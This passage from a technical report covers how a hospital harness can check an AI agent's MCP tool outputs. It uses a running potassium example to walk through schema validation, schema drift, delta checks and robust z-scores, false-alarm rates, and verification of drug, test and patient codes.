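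An earlier copy of the survey, *What MCP clients actually do with tool results*, recommends putting a short summary in a tool result's text and the full data in its structured part, to keep large datasets out of the model's context. But if a client passes on only the text, the model would depend on a summary that no schema check covers.

For clinical use, it seems safer for the harness to validate the structured data, use it to generate the text the model reads, and discard the server's text. The model then loses anything the server put only in its text, such as a laboratory's comment, unless the schema has a field for it.

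### How many servers send data that a schema can check?

A companion survey, *What MCP servers actually put on the wire*, covers the code of 22 open-source servers, mostly popular ones from a June 2026 ranking.

Only three of the servers sent structured data: Apify, Desktop Commander and XcodeBuildMCP. Eight sent JSON as plain text, including the servers for GitHub, Notion and Stripe. Ten sent text meant for reading, such as a description or a formatted table. Tavily's search service, for example, produces structured data with a score for each result, but its server turns this into prose.

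For the last server, the database company Supabase wrote an output schema for every database tool, but another layer of its software removes both the schema and the structured data before they reach the client. The survey reports that 18 of the 22 servers never send structured data, but Supabase brings the total to 19.

The survey covers servers chosen to illustrate different designs, so its three in 22 is not an estimate of how common output schemas are among all public MCP tools. It also counts what servers send rather than how many tools declare a schema. None of the servers is medical, and a hospital's record system may well provide more structure.

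The survey attributes the low number to a cycle in which most clients give the model only text, so servers put everything in the text, which leaves clients little reason to use structured data. The main SDKs have supported structured output since 2025, so the tools already exist. The three servers that send structured data do so mainly to display results on screen.

A hospital can still check some of these outputs. If a server sends JSON as text, the harness can parse it and validate it against a schema the hospital wrote. Prose is much harder to check because the harness first has to extract the values, which can introduce errors.

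### Checks in the server, the gateway and the client

The official Python SDK builds the check into the server. A developer declares what type of data a function returns, and the SDK turns this declaration into the output schema. Model Context Protocol's *Structured Output* describes a weather tool that must return a temperature, a humidity and a description. When its data source stops sending the humidity, the SDK blocks the incomplete result and returns an error.

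A schema check helps agents because it can turn a silent fault into an explicit error, which agents notice more often. It catches only faults that violate the schema.

Developers can switch the check off, for instance when they want a tool to return only text. They can also disable it by accident if a function returns a custom type whose fields have no declared types. The SDK cannot build a schema for that type and gives no warning. The model then receives a line such as "<server.Station object at 0x7f539d75b230>" instead of the data.

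The official TypeScript SDK also validates structured data before it leaves the server. It sends clients the schema so they can repeat the check, as Model Context Protocol's *Tools* explains.

A gateway could apply the same check to every tool in a hospital, but there is little public evidence of how well this works for outputs. Caldeira (2026), in *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12*, describes a gateway as one possible place for validation. In the accompanying demonstration, however, the gateway only forwards calls, and the server checks the agent's requests rather than the tool's results.

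According to PolicyLayer's *What is Structured Tool Output?*, an output schema makes it easier for a gateway to inspect or remove a particular field, such as one that contains passwords, before the result reaches the client. PolicyLayer sells the gateway it describes, and the description is not a test of it.

The July 2026 version of MCP also puts the tool's name in a request header, so a gateway can route requests without opening them (Model Context Protocol, 2026). To check an output, the gateway still has to read the whole result, which takes more work and gives it access to patient data.

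Caldeira's demonstration also shows a difference between input and output errors. An agent tried to transfer $12,500 without a required approval code. One version of the server named the missing field, so the agent added the code from its instructions and succeeded on the second attempt. The other version returned only "transfer rejected", and the agent didn't try again.

A detailed message helped because the agent could correct its own request. It can't correct a laboratory result with a missing value, and a model that tries to fill the gap may invent a number. When an output fails the check, the model should receive a notice that the result is unavailable, and the technical details should go to the staff who maintain the tool. The Python SDK already does roughly this. It writes the name of the missing field to the server's log and gives the model a general error.

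### When a check hides the real error

A badly placed schema check can hide a tool's error message from an agent. *Missing or wrong structuredContent blocks tools from reporting error* (Areo-Joe, 2025) described such a fault in the TypeScript SDK. A tool can mark a result as an error and explain what went wrong, but the server's code first checked the result against the output schema. An error message doesn't normally contain the data that the schema requires, so the check failed and the message never reached the caller.

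Suppose the laboratory system reports that a patient's record is locked and that the agent should try again in a minute. With this fault, the agent would instead receive an error about missing structured data. It might conclude that the tool is broken and use last week's potassium result from a note.

Developers soon linked a fix for the server, but the client had a similar problem. In April 2026, bokelley reported in *fix(client): skip outputSchema validation when result is an error* that the client checked any structured data it received, even in an error. A tool that returned a structured error code therefore triggered a second error that hid the first. The client's code already had a comment that the check should not apply to errors, but the condition was missing in two places.

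*Cursor keeps on validating MCP structuredContent for "isError":true* describes similar behaviour in Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent. The documentation for version 2 of the Model Context Protocol's TypeScript SDK states that the SDK skips output validation for all results marked as errors.

Skipping the schema check for error results is sensible, but it leaves a gap because a faulty or hostile server can mark any result as an error. The protocol recommends that clients show errors to the model so that it can recover. If an error message contains a potassium value, the harness should not let the agent treat it as a measurement. A separate, simple schema for error results, with a fixed list of error codes, would close part of this gap.

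The output check runs after the tool has done its work, as dgenio points out in *Clarify and improve behavior when tool output fails schema validation*. If the tool changes something and its output fails the check, the caller sees an error even though the change may have gone through.

For example, an agent orders 40 mEq of potassium for a patient who needs it. The hospital system accepts the order, but its confirmation lacks a required field and fails the schema check. If the agent treats this as a failed order and tries again, the patient could get 80 mEq. dgenio proposes a distinct error code so that clients can tell this situation apart from an ordinary failure. The agent should also look for the first order in the record before it sends another.

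### How strict should a schema be?

Strict schemas catch more faults, but they also block correct results when the format changes harmlessly. The potassium schema above accepts only the unit mmol/L, so a result that a laboratory reports in mEq/L fails the check, even though the number is the same in both units for potassium. A new field for the analyser's name would also fail, because the schema forbids extra fields.

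Some of these failures could be dangerous. When a potassium level is too high for the analyser to measure exactly, a laboratory may report it as text such as ">10.0". The schema requires a number, so it would reject one of the most urgent results the agent could receive. If the harness then reported that it had found no potassium result, the clinician might assume nobody had tested the patient.

Developers have met the same problem in ordinary software. In *Add ValidationOptions for lenient output schema validation*, lorenss-m (August 2025) proposed an option for the Python client to issue a warning instead of stopping when a result doesn't match its schema, because strict checks broke connections to servers that didn't follow their own schemas. One reviewer found the option reasonable because the protocol only recommends that clients check results, but noted that people often ignore warnings.

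*Xcode 26.3 MCP server output missing `structredContent`* reports that a server in Apple's programming software declared an output schema but returned its data only as text. This breaks the protocol's rule for servers, and a strict client would reject the result even though the text contained everything the user needed.

Loosening the schema can let bad results through. A schema that requires only that the output be an object, for example, accepts an empty result, a result without a unit and a result for the wrong test. Such a schema may be worse than none if staff see that validation is switched on and assume that it protects them.

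A better compromise is to be strict about the fields that affect the decision and more tolerant of the rest. For a potassium result, the schema should require the patient, test, value, unit and collection time, each in the right form. It can list several equivalent units and define a separate format for results such as ">10.0". The harness can allow extra fields but remove them before the model reads the result, so that a new field doesn't stop the work or add unchecked text to the context.

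Automatic conversion is another form of tolerance. Pydantic, the library behind the Python SDK's check, can by default convert the text "4.1" into the number 4.1, so the first faulty return might be converted and pass the check. This is convenient, but it can hide a change in the data source. The server should log these conversions so that someone can investigate a sudden increase.

### What happens when the format changes?

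Tools change over time, and their outputs may stop matching what the agent expects. Developers call this schema drift. It is hardest to notice when the output is plain text.

Datalayer's *Results* describes a server for Jupyter, a program for writing and running code. One of the server's tools used to return a table as text, and agents found fields by counting columns. When the columns moved, the agent read the wrong column and continued without an error. In a laboratory table, an agent making the same mistake could read the lower limit of the normal range, such as 3.5, as the patient's potassium. Datalayer now sends structured data alongside the text, so software can find a field by its name.

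A schema check catches some kinds of drift. If a laboratory renames `value` to `result`, the required field is missing and the check fails. But the check can't detect a change in meaning that leaves the form intact. For instance, an update might fill `collected_at` with the time the laboratory uploaded the result rather than the time a nurse drew the blood. Every result would still pass, and old samples would look recent.

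A schema check can also miss changes to a tool's output when the schema is generated automatically. The Python SDK generates the schema from the code, so a change to the declared output also changes the schema. A client that simply downloads the latest schema will accept the new results because they match it, even if they no longer suit the hospital's agent.

A schema check can also reject correct results if its schema is out of date. pantanurag555 (2025) added output checks to the Java client, which stores each tool's schema and refreshes the stored schemas when it encounters a tool it doesn't know. If a known tool changes its schema, a client like this could keep checking results against the old one.

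The July 2026 version of MCP reduces this risk by letting a server specify how long its list of tools remains fresh. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, the period is five minutes. Servers can also notify clients when the list changes. However, tool definitions have no version field, so a client can't easily tell a small correction from a change that would break the agent.

Developers can add a schema version themselves. XcodeBuildMCP, one of the three servers that send structured data, includes its schema's name and version with its results. A hospital could require a particular version with a single `enum` rule, but this works only if the tool's developers update the version number whenever they change what a field means.

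For a tool that supports clinical decisions, the hospital should also keep its own approved copy of the output schema. The harness can compare this copy with the server's current schema and alert staff if they differ. Staff can then review the change and test the agent on a few known results, including one from an old sample and one with very high potassium, before the agent uses the new version. These tests matter because the meaning of an output may change without any change to the schema.

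## How can an implausible or outdated value be detected?

A schema check tests the form of a single result. Software can catch a correctly formed but implausible or outdated value only by comparing it with something else, such as a limit, the current time, another field or the patient's earlier results.

Hospital laboratories already check results against limits before releasing them. *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory* (Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro, 2021) describes three kinds of limits. Alert limits apply to the value itself, change limits to its difference from the patient's previous result, and prediction limits to its relation to another measurement. But only 25% to 40% of laboratories with automatic release use change limits, so the developers of a hospital agent can't assume that the laboratory has compared a result with the patient's previous one.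 A fault can also arise in the database or the tool after the laboratory releases the result.

### Fixed limits

The simplest check compares a value with a minimum and a maximum, as the potassium schema does. Two pairs of limits are more useful, with an outer pair to identify values that no living patient could have and an inner pair to identify values that are possible but urgent. A hospital might keep the schema's limits of 0 and 15 mmol/L as the outer pair and ask a person to confirm anything below 2.5 or above 6.5, but the false 2.9 would still pass both checks.

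Limits work best when a quantity has a natural range. Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning*, used a language model to extract data from the notes of stroke patients. One of their rules required the stroke severity score to be a whole number from 0 to 42, which is the full range of the scale. This rule would reject a score of 50, but it would accept a 14 that the model extracted from a note recording a 4.

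### Rules that combine fields

Two values can each be plausible but inconsistent with each other. A clinical example comes from a Boston hospital group that was moving to a new record system. *Design and implementation of an end-to-end AI-driven colonoscopy recall workflow at scale* (Mohapatra, Porth and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-4 Turbo read the letters and procedure reports of 118,181 patients and extracted the time until each patient's next colonoscopy. The software then loaded this interval into the new record for doctors to use. The model's output fed a later step, as it would in an agent, although the model did not choose its own next step.

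The team listed every distinct value in each field for about 1,000 records, which quickly exposed entries such as "PARSE ERROR". On the full set, they calculated values the model had not returned, such as the patient's age at the next colonoscopy, and looked for outliers. Intervals under six months usually belonged to a clinic visit. Very long intervals, which would bring patients back well past the usual screening age, mostly came from the model reading a calendar year as an interval. In an earlier test, GPT-4 had similarly turned a recall at age 45 into a recall in 45 years.

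The first check found errors in about one case in 1,000 and the second in about one in 10,000. The true error rate was probably higher. In 326 notes that clinicians had also read, the model twice invented an interval, such as three months or seven years, when the letter gave none for colonoscopy. That is about six in 1,000, although the sample is too small for a precise rate. The six-month limit would catch an interval of three months but miss one of seven years, which is ordinary.

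Mohapatra and colleagues did not measure how many patients the checks protected. They added a comment to each interval with the name of its source document and a request for the clinician to confirm the interval. That comment may be the only protection against an invented interval of seven years.

### When is a result too old?

An age check subtracts the sample's collection time from the current time and compares the difference with a limit. If the hospital accepts results up to 24 hours old for a potassium order, a potassium result of 3.1 from last week fails. A result should also fail if its collection time is missing or in the future. A future time usually means a clock or time zone is wrong.

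How recent a result must be depends on the task and on what has happened to the patient since the result. A potassium result from three hours ago is normally recent enough, but not if a nurse has given potassium since then. A good rule would also check for events that make a result obsolete, such as a new dose or a newer sample that the laboratory is still processing. The harness should run the check again just before the order.

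Dates in free text are harder to check. In the stroke study, complex expressions of time caused 28% of the errors reviewers identified. The model had trouble with phrases such as "hypertension diagnosed several years ago", which don't state whether the patient still has the condition.

Information of any age can be outdated if something else has replaced it. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 agent tasks, includes such cases. In one, a user can't connect to a company network. The knowledge base returns one article with instructions to install a program and another that mentions the company is replacing that program. No call produces an error, and a second search returns the same two articles.

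| Fault in the data | Situation | Models that passed all three trials | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | An article recommends a program that the company is replacing | 2 of 14 | 0.698 |
| Contradictory | Tasks fall due on days that the calendar shows as full | 0 of 14 | 0.224 |
| Partly corrupted | One scheduled job failed because someone had disabled another | 10 of 14 | 0.749 |

A trial counted as a pass if it scored at least 0.75. The average score for the stale article case was close to that, so many models probably handled part of the task. The contradiction case was much harder, and no model passed a single trial. The two services were each consistent on their own, so an agent had to compare them to see the conflict. The corrupted case may have been easier because the agent could see that a job had failed.

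Each row covers only one task, and the models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are no longer the newest. Even so, a short rule that compares due dates with the calendar could have caught the contradiction. Detecting the stale article would require a field that names its replacement. Medical records in the FHIR format have a similar field, called status, which can mark a result as corrected or entered in error. A harness should read that field before it accepts a result.

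### Comparison with the previous result

Laboratories call the comparison with a patient's previous result a delta check. According to *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*, Nosanchuk and Gottman proposed it in 1974 to find samples with the wrong patient's name. The usual formula gives the change as a percentage:

D = (current result − previous result) / previous result × 100

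A hospital can set the limits from its own data. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro calculated D for 21,887 pairs of potassium results and used the 5th and 95th percentiles, −19% and +22%, as the limits. By design, about 10% of ordinary pairs fall outside them.

The other common way starts from biology. The reference change value is the largest change that chance alone is likely to produce:

RCV = √2 × Z × √(CVa² + CVi²)

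CVa is the imprecision of the measurement and CVi is the natural variation within one person, both in percent. The √2 accounts for variation in both results, and Z sets the false alarm rate. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* (Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues, 2026) used a CVa of 2.5% and a CVi of 4.7% for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, with a Z of 2.58 for a false alarm rate of 1%. This gives a limit of 19%.

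The potassium example shows how a delta check can go wrong. The patient's previous result, from last week, is 3.1. The check flags today's correct result of 4.1 because it is 32% higher, but passes the false 2.9 because it is only 6% lower. If the patient had a result of 4.0 from yesterday and the check used that instead, it would pass 4.1 and flag 2.9, which is 28% lower. A delta check therefore depends heavily on which earlier result it uses and whether that result was right.

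### Do delta checks find mislabelled samples?

*Delta check practices and outcomes* (Schifman, Talbert and Souers, 2017), a survey of 49 laboratories, provides the largest body of evidence here. The laboratories recorded 6,541 delta check alerts in 4,505 testing episodes. Only 12 episodes (0.3%) involved a mislabelled sample. Damaged or cloudy samples, contamination and clotting were more common, but testing problems of every kind made up only about 5% of episodes. Physiological changes in the patient explained 1,472 episodes, and treatments and transfusions explained many others.

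Potassium alerts revealed testing problems more often than alerts for most other tests. Ford (2015), who interviewed two of the researchers for a laboratory magazine, reports that 14% of the potassium alerts that staff investigated revealed a testing problem, compared with 2.5% for creatinine. The previous sample was at fault in 23.8% of all testing problems, yet laboratories checked the current sample 36 times more often. An agent's harness could easily repeat this mistake if it assumes the stored value is correct.

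The survey covers only samples that triggered an alert, so it can't show how many mislabelled samples went unnoticed. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro examined which blood tests could reveal the errors in 43 faulty reports from their hospital. Checks on potassium alone detected 6 of the 12 mislabelled samples, while checks on creatinine detected 10. Potassium was better at detecting contamination from a drip, identifying 21 of 30 cases. Checking potassium, albumin, creatinine, glucose and haemoglobin together detected all 43 faulty reports.

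Combining tests works well because an error often affects several of them. Suppose saline from a drip has diluted the sample and lowered the potassium from 4.1 to 2.9. The sample would then be about 29% saline, so albumin, calcium and creatinine would also read about 29% too low. If the patient's true values had not changed, all three would fall below their lower limits (−17%, −10% and −25%) and raise an alarm, even though the potassium passes. An agent that requests only potassium would miss the error, so it may be better for the harness to retrieve the whole panel.

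The perfect score is probably inflated, however, because laboratory staff had already found all 43 errors with their usual checks, so the sample contains none of the errors they missed. Combining tests also raises more false alarms. If each of five tests flags 10% of sound results and the tests vary independently, 41% of sound reports would trigger at least one alarm. In practice the tests are related, so the share is likely lower. Results in children are weaker. *Optimized Delta Check Rules for Detecting Misidentified Specimens in Children* covered 57 tests and found accuracies of only 0.50 to 0.81.

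### A score from the patient's whole history

A delta check uses one earlier result, while a z-score can use many. The ordinary version subtracts the average from the new value and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. A single wrong number in the history can distort both. A robust z-score uses medians instead:

robust z = (x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the earlier results from their own median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. A common rule flags scores above 3.5 or below −3.5.

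Suppose the patient's seven earlier results are 3.1, 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.2, 4.3 and 41, where the 41 is an uncorrected decimal error. The median is 4.0. The sorted distances from it are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 37, so the MAD is 0.2. The false 2.9 scores −1.1 / 0.297, or −3.7, and the check flags it. An ordinary z-score would be only −0.4, because the 41 raises the average to 9.2 and the standard deviation to 14.

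The table applies the four checks to the correct result and the four silent errors. All results except last week's 3.1 have a collection time from today.

| Returned value | Fixed limit | Age limit of 24 hours | Change from last week's 3.1 | Robust z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1, correct | Passes | Passes | +32%, flagged | 0.3, passes |
| 41 | Fails | Passes | +1,223%, flagged | 125, flagged |
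| 3.1, from last week | Passes | Fails | 0%, passes | −3.0, passes |
| 3.3, from another patient | Passes | Passes | +6%, passes | −2.4, passes |
| 2.9, false | Passes | Passes | −6%, passes | −3.7, flagged |

The other patient's 3.3 passes every check, so the harness has to verify the patient's identity separately. The robust score catches the 2.9 only because this patient's potassium is usually steady. If the MAD were 0.4, the score would be −1.9 and the false result would pass every check in the table. A new patient has no earlier results to compare against. The MAD can be zero if more than half of the earlier results are identical, so the software needs a minimum MAD to avoid dividing by zero.

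### Learned detectors

A learned detector finds unusual combinations of results without a person writing each rule. Researchers usually train one on pairs of earlier and later results from the same patient, after switching some of the later results between patients to imitate mislabelling. The detector learns which differences within a pair suggest a switch. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)* describes an experiment of this kind by Rosenbaum and Baron, who used patients with 11 tests repeated within 36 hours.

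These detectors can separate switched from genuine pairs very well. *Development and characterization of neural network-based multianalyte delta checks* cites a score of 0.97 out of 1 for one learned method and 0.90 for the best delta check on a single test. That test measured average red blood cell size, which changes little in one person but differs between people.

A general language model may be a poor choice for detecting implausible values. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026), a review of laboratory AI, describes a test in which trained healthcare professionals outperformed GPT-4 at recognising simulated drip contamination, though newer models may do better. The same research group later trained a detector on a very large set of routine blood tests, and it found contaminated samples that the laboratory had missed. According to the review,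 most of the evidence for these detectors comes from past data rather than daily use.

Doctors seem to act on errors that laboratories miss. *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts* used a learned detector to estimate that drip fluid had contaminated about 2% of the inpatient blood-count sets it examined. Dilution makes a patient look anaemic, and the study linked such results to 2,376 potentially unnecessary transfusions at two institutions in 2024. That figure is an estimate from records, and doctors may have had other reasons for some of the transfusions.

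Anomaly scores can also flag strange text in a tool output, but planted instructions often look ordinary and need their own defences.

### Why are most alarms false?

When errors are rare, most alarms are false even if the check is far more accurate than the agents in Kraishan's trials. Suppose one result in 1,000 is wrong, and a check catches 90% of wrong results but also flags 1% of correct ones. Out of 100,000 results, 100 are wrong and the check flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 correct results. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are real.

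One in 1,000 is a realistic rate for mislabelling. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* gives the same estimate for tubes with the wrong patient's blood, but describes it as too low because many cases go unreported. *Evaluation of 18 quality indicators from the external quality assurance preanalytical programme* lists typical rates between about 0.01% and 0.1% from three quality programmes. These programmes count only the cases laboratories noticed.

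A second test on the flagged results can remove most of the false alarms. If it is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, it confirms 81 of the 90 real errors and wrongly confirms about 10 of the 999 false alarms, so about 89% of the remaining alarms are real.

| Share of results that are wrong | Real alarms after one test | Real alarms after two tests |
|---|---|---|
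| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 89% |
| 1 in 50 | 65% | 99% |

The gain comes with more missed errors, because the two tests together catch 81% of them instead of 90%. The gain also disappears if both tests make the same mistakes. Running a diluted sample through the analyser again would give 2.9 again, so the second test should use a fresh sample from the other arm.

Published detectors have the same problem. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe a study by Graham and colleagues of a learned detector for mislabelled blood counts, mostly in children. When the researchers simulated a realistic, low error rate, between 1% and 67% of the alarms were real, depending on the threshold. A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more errors, so the best choice depends on what the agent will do with the result.

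### Layered checks in the stroke pipeline

Alarms are much more reliable when errors are common, as they were in a study by Kim and colleagues. Their pipeline used Llama 3 8B, a small language model, to extract data from the records of 1,166 patients in Seoul, and a second model used the data to predict how well they would recover. The records were from past cases, and no doctor relied on the pipeline for care.

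| Stage | Accuracy of the extracted data |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 64.9% |
| With fixed rules | 74.8% |
| With a check against passages from the note | 86.0% |
| With review by clinicians | 97.0% |

The rules alone removed more than a quarter of the errors. Next, software retrieved three passages from the original note and prompted the model to confirm or correct each value. A further check compared the extracted records with 200 validated ones and flagged the extracted records least similar to them.

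Of the 93 records that this last check flagged, 58 (62%) contained at least one error. Reviewers also examined 182 randomly chosen records that no check had flagged, and 7 (4%) contained an error. The flags were therefore a good guide to which records clinicians should review, but some records with errors weren't flagged.

The final rise to 97% is harder to interpret. Reviewers found errors in 76 records, or 6.5% of the patients, so correcting them could raise accuracy by at most 6.5 percentage points, but the reported gain is 11 points. The researchers also retrained the model on the corrections, which may explain the rest of the gain. If so, the 97% reflects both human review and retraining.

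### A real emergency also looks like an error

A potassium of 7.8 may mean that red blood cells burst in the tube and released their potassium, or that the patient's kidneys have failed and the heart could stop. Both would trigger the same alarms. *Post-analytical laboratory work*, a set of national recommendations from Croatia, states that a large change between two results can indicate either a real change in the patient or a problem with the sample.

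Real changes in patients' test results are common in hospitals. Yilmaz and colleagues set their creatinine limit to give no more than 1% false alarms in people whose health is stable. In real results with no added errors, 17% of comparisons exceeded the limit, as did 21% among inpatients. A harness that deleted every anomaly would remove many of the results doctors most need to see, and the agent might then use an older, normal value.

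An anomaly should therefore lead to confirmation. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, also from Croatia, advises laboratories not to release critical values automatically, but to have a person validate them and report them to the clinician immediately. A hospital agent could follow the same rule by showing the clinician the 7.8 at once, marking it as unconfirmed, suggesting a repeat sample and leaving any order to the clinician.

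A repeat sample often confirms a surprising value. Ford reports that in the survey of 49 laboratories, the large change was still present in 69.4% of repeat samples. Some of these cases may reflect a mistake in the sample taken before the surprising one rather than a change in the patient.

Blocking a value can also cause harm if the fallback is worse. In the Boston project, the original plan was to load default intervals into the new record, and more than 70% of these would have been longer than the patient needed. An uncertain interval with a request for confirmation was probably safer than the default.

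### Monitoring a tool over time

Some faults are too small to detect in one result. If an analyser starts to read 15% too low, a potassium of 4.1 becomes about 3.5, which raises no alarm. The fault is much easier to detect across many patients, because all their results shift in the same direction.

Yilmaz and colleagues used delta checks for this purpose. Their method gives each creatinine result a score of +1 if it has risen by more than the limit, −1 if it has fallen by more than the limit, and 0 otherwise. It then adds up the scores of the last 20 patients and converts the total to a percentage. An alarm goes off when this percentage is above +35% or below −30% three times in a row.

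The researchers added errors of 15% to one week of real results, divided into 55 batches. The method detected 96% of the errors, typically within 18 minutes and after about 30 patients. It also raised a false alarm in 8 of the 55 batches when no error had been added, or about one a day. The researchers chose the alarm limits using the same data, so the method may perform worse in another laboratory.

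A hospital could monitor the outputs of an agent's tools in a similar way. The harness could track the median value, the share of missing fields, the share of results that fail each check, and the usual age of a result on arrival. If an update puts the upload time in the collection-time field, every result still passes the schema, but the typical age might drop from 90 minutes to 5. Staff could then investigate before the agent treats an old sample as a new one.

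Monitoring can't identify a single bad result, so it has to run alongside the other checks. It also reacts to harmless changes. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad note that season, patient age and the proportion of inpatients can all shift a laboratory's results. For example, if a hospital opens a new kidney ward, its typical potassium and creatinine results may rise even though every tool works correctly.

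## How are drugs, tests, diagnoses and patients verified?

The other patient's potassium of 3.3 passed the schema check and every anomaly check because nothing was wrong with the number itself. To catch such errors, the harness has to verify the clinical entities in a tool output: drugs, diagnoses, laboratory tests, procedures and patients.

A system must verify that a drug, test, diagnosis or patient exists and is the one the clinician meant. Software can usually confirm that a drug exists by looking it up in an official list, but the drug it finds may still be the wrong one.

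### Codes for drugs, tests and diagnoses

Names are unreliable for verification because "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" refer to the same condition, and "potassium" can refer to a blood test or a urine test. Hospitals therefore use clinical terminologies, which are maintained lists of medical concepts with a code for each.

| Standard | What it covers | Use in checking a tool output |
|---|---|---|
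| RxNorm | Drugs, with their ingredients, strengths and dose forms | Shows which product a drug code refers to |
| SNOMED CT | Clinical concepts such as findings, disorders and procedures | Gives different wordings of a condition the same code |
| LOINC | Laboratory tests and other measurements | Separates serum potassium from urine potassium |
| ICD | Diagnoses, often for billing and statistics | Shows which diagnosis a code in the record refers to |
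| UCUM | Units of measurement | Separates valid units from misspelled ones |
| FHIR | The format of the exchanged record | Defines the fields for the code, unit and patient |

A full check has six steps:

1. Find the mention of the entity in the tool output.
2. Map it to a code, which is called normalisation.
3. Confirm that the code exists, is active and matches the name beside it.
4. Check the details, such as the unit of a test or the strength, dose form and route of a drug.
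5. Check whether the text denies the entity, and when it applied.
6. Confirm that the record belongs to the patient the clinician asked about.

Only free text needs the first two steps. A laboratory result with a LOINC code can start at step 3. *A review for navigating the trade-offs* (Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for radiology reports that works in a similar order. It finds terms such as "lung", standardises them, checks for phrases such as "no evidence of metastasis", and then links related terms. Its F1 scores for identifying where a cancer had spread ranged from 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the type of cancer.

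### What does a FHIR validator test?

HL7, which publishes FHIR, lists what a validator should check in a health record: its structure, how often each field appears, the type of each value, the rules that link one field to another, and codes and their names. The validator sends the codes and names to a terminology server, which stores terminologies and looks up codes in them. A schema file can't check codes and names from a list as large as LOINC because it has no connection to such a server.

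The server's code-validation operation takes a code and, optionally, the name that came with it, the version of the terminology and a date. It returns true or false, along with an error message and the recommended name. In an example from HL7, a program submits the LOINC code 1963-8 with the name "test". The code is real, but the server returns false because the correct name is "Bicarbonate [Moles/volume] in Serum".

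Suppose a fault in the laboratory's software sends the hospital agent a potassium result with this bicarbonate code. Laboratories often measure both on the same blood sample and report both in mmol/L, so the unit would not reveal the error. The server would reject the result because "Potassium" is the wrong name for the code, but if the tool returned only the code, the server would have no name to compare and would accept it. The harness should therefore send both the code and the name, and treat the check as incomplete if the name is missing.

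FHIR also allows one result to have several codes, such as the hospital's own code and a LOINC code. HL7's operation returns true if at least one of them is in the terminology. The server may check whether the codes conflict, but it doesn't have to. It is safer for the harness to submit each code separately.

The next table compares a validator that uses a terminology server with a direct comparison against the clinician's request for this patient's serum potassium.

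| What the tool returns | Validator with terminology server | Comparison with the request |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1, named "Potassium" but with the bicarbonate code | Fails | Fails |
| 38, with the correct code for urine potassium | Passes | Fails |
| 3.3, from another patient | Passes | Fails |
| 2.9, false | Passes | Passes |

A hospital can automate part of this comparison with a value set, a list of the codes that are acceptable for a given purpose. For this task, the value set would contain only the codes for potassium in serum or plasma. HL7 defines a second operation that checks whether a code belongs to a given value set, and the urine result would fail that check. Here the terminology server helps establish which test the clinician meant, but only because someone at the hospital had already put that choice in the list.

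Units need a separate check, because a result can have a valid unit that differs from the one in the agent's threshold. This rarely matters for potassium, but a normal glucose of 5.5 mmol/L is about 99 mg/dL. Capitalization can also matter. In UCUM's usual notation, "mg" is a milligram and "Mg" is a megagram, or a tonne. RxNorm writes milligrams as "MG", so software has to convert RxNorm strengths before comparing them with UCUM units.

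### A real drug with a similar name

Buspirone treats anxiety, while bupropion is an antidepressant that can cause seizures. Suppose a clinician asks the hospital agent to renew a patient's 15 mg buspirone tablets, and the agent misspells the drug's name when it queries a drug database.

Many databases return the nearest match when they can't find a name. An older version of the National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm API*, for example, has a function that finds the RxNorm concepts closest to a given name. This helps when a doctor mistypes a name, but it can also return the wrong drug for an unknown name without any error message.

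In this invented case, the database returns bupropion. The harness then retrieves the drug's record with the National Library of Medicine's *getRxcuiHistoryStatus* function. The function's sample record is for a 150 mg extended-release bupropion tablet for quitting smoking.

| Check | Clinician's request | RxNorm record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code exists and is active | Not stated | Active | Passes |
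| Name matches the code | Not stated | Bupropion | Passes |
| Route | Oral | Oral | Passes |
| Ingredient | Buspirone | Bupropion | Fails |
| Strength | 15 mg | 150 mg | Fails |
| Dose form | Tablet | Extended-release tablet | Fails |

Checking the strength and dose form gives extra protection here, but it won't always. Hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, both come as 25 mg oral tablets. If the database returned hydralazine for hydroxyzine, only checking the ingredient would catch the mistake.

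The harness must also compare the ingredient with the clinician's original words rather than the agent's request, because the agent may have misread "buspirone" and requested bupropion. If the clinician wrote the wrong drug, comparing the ingredient with the order won't catch the error. The harness could still check whether the patient's record contains a diagnosis that fits the drug. Doctors often prescribe drugs for reasons that aren't in the record, so a missing diagnosis should only prompt a question.

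### Does the record belong to the right patient?

A patient number is harder to verify than a drug code because a wrong number in a hospital nearly always belongs to another real patient. For example, a FHIR validator would have passed the wrong-patient data in Ghafouri's altered runs. HL7 classes several related checks as business rules, which are outside the FHIR specification, so the hospital has to add them itself. These include finding duplicates, confirming that a reference leads to an existing record, and checking that the user has permission to read it.

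The simplest rule is to set the patient's identity at the start of the task. The harness takes the patient number from the chart the clinician has open, inserts it into every request so that the agent cannot mistype it, and rejects any result with a different number. If a clinician identifies the patient only by name, the harness should ask for a second detail, such as a date of birth, because two patients on the same ward can share a name.

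An exact comparison of patient numbers will sometimes reject the right patient, because hospitals merge duplicate records and an older result may still have the replaced number. The harness needs to follow the official link between the two numbers, since a model that guesses from similar names could join the records of two different people.

These checks cannot detect that the wrong patient's blood went into the tube. The label, the code and the patient number would all be correct, and only the comparisons with earlier results described above could raise suspicion.

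### Denied, past and excluded diagnoses

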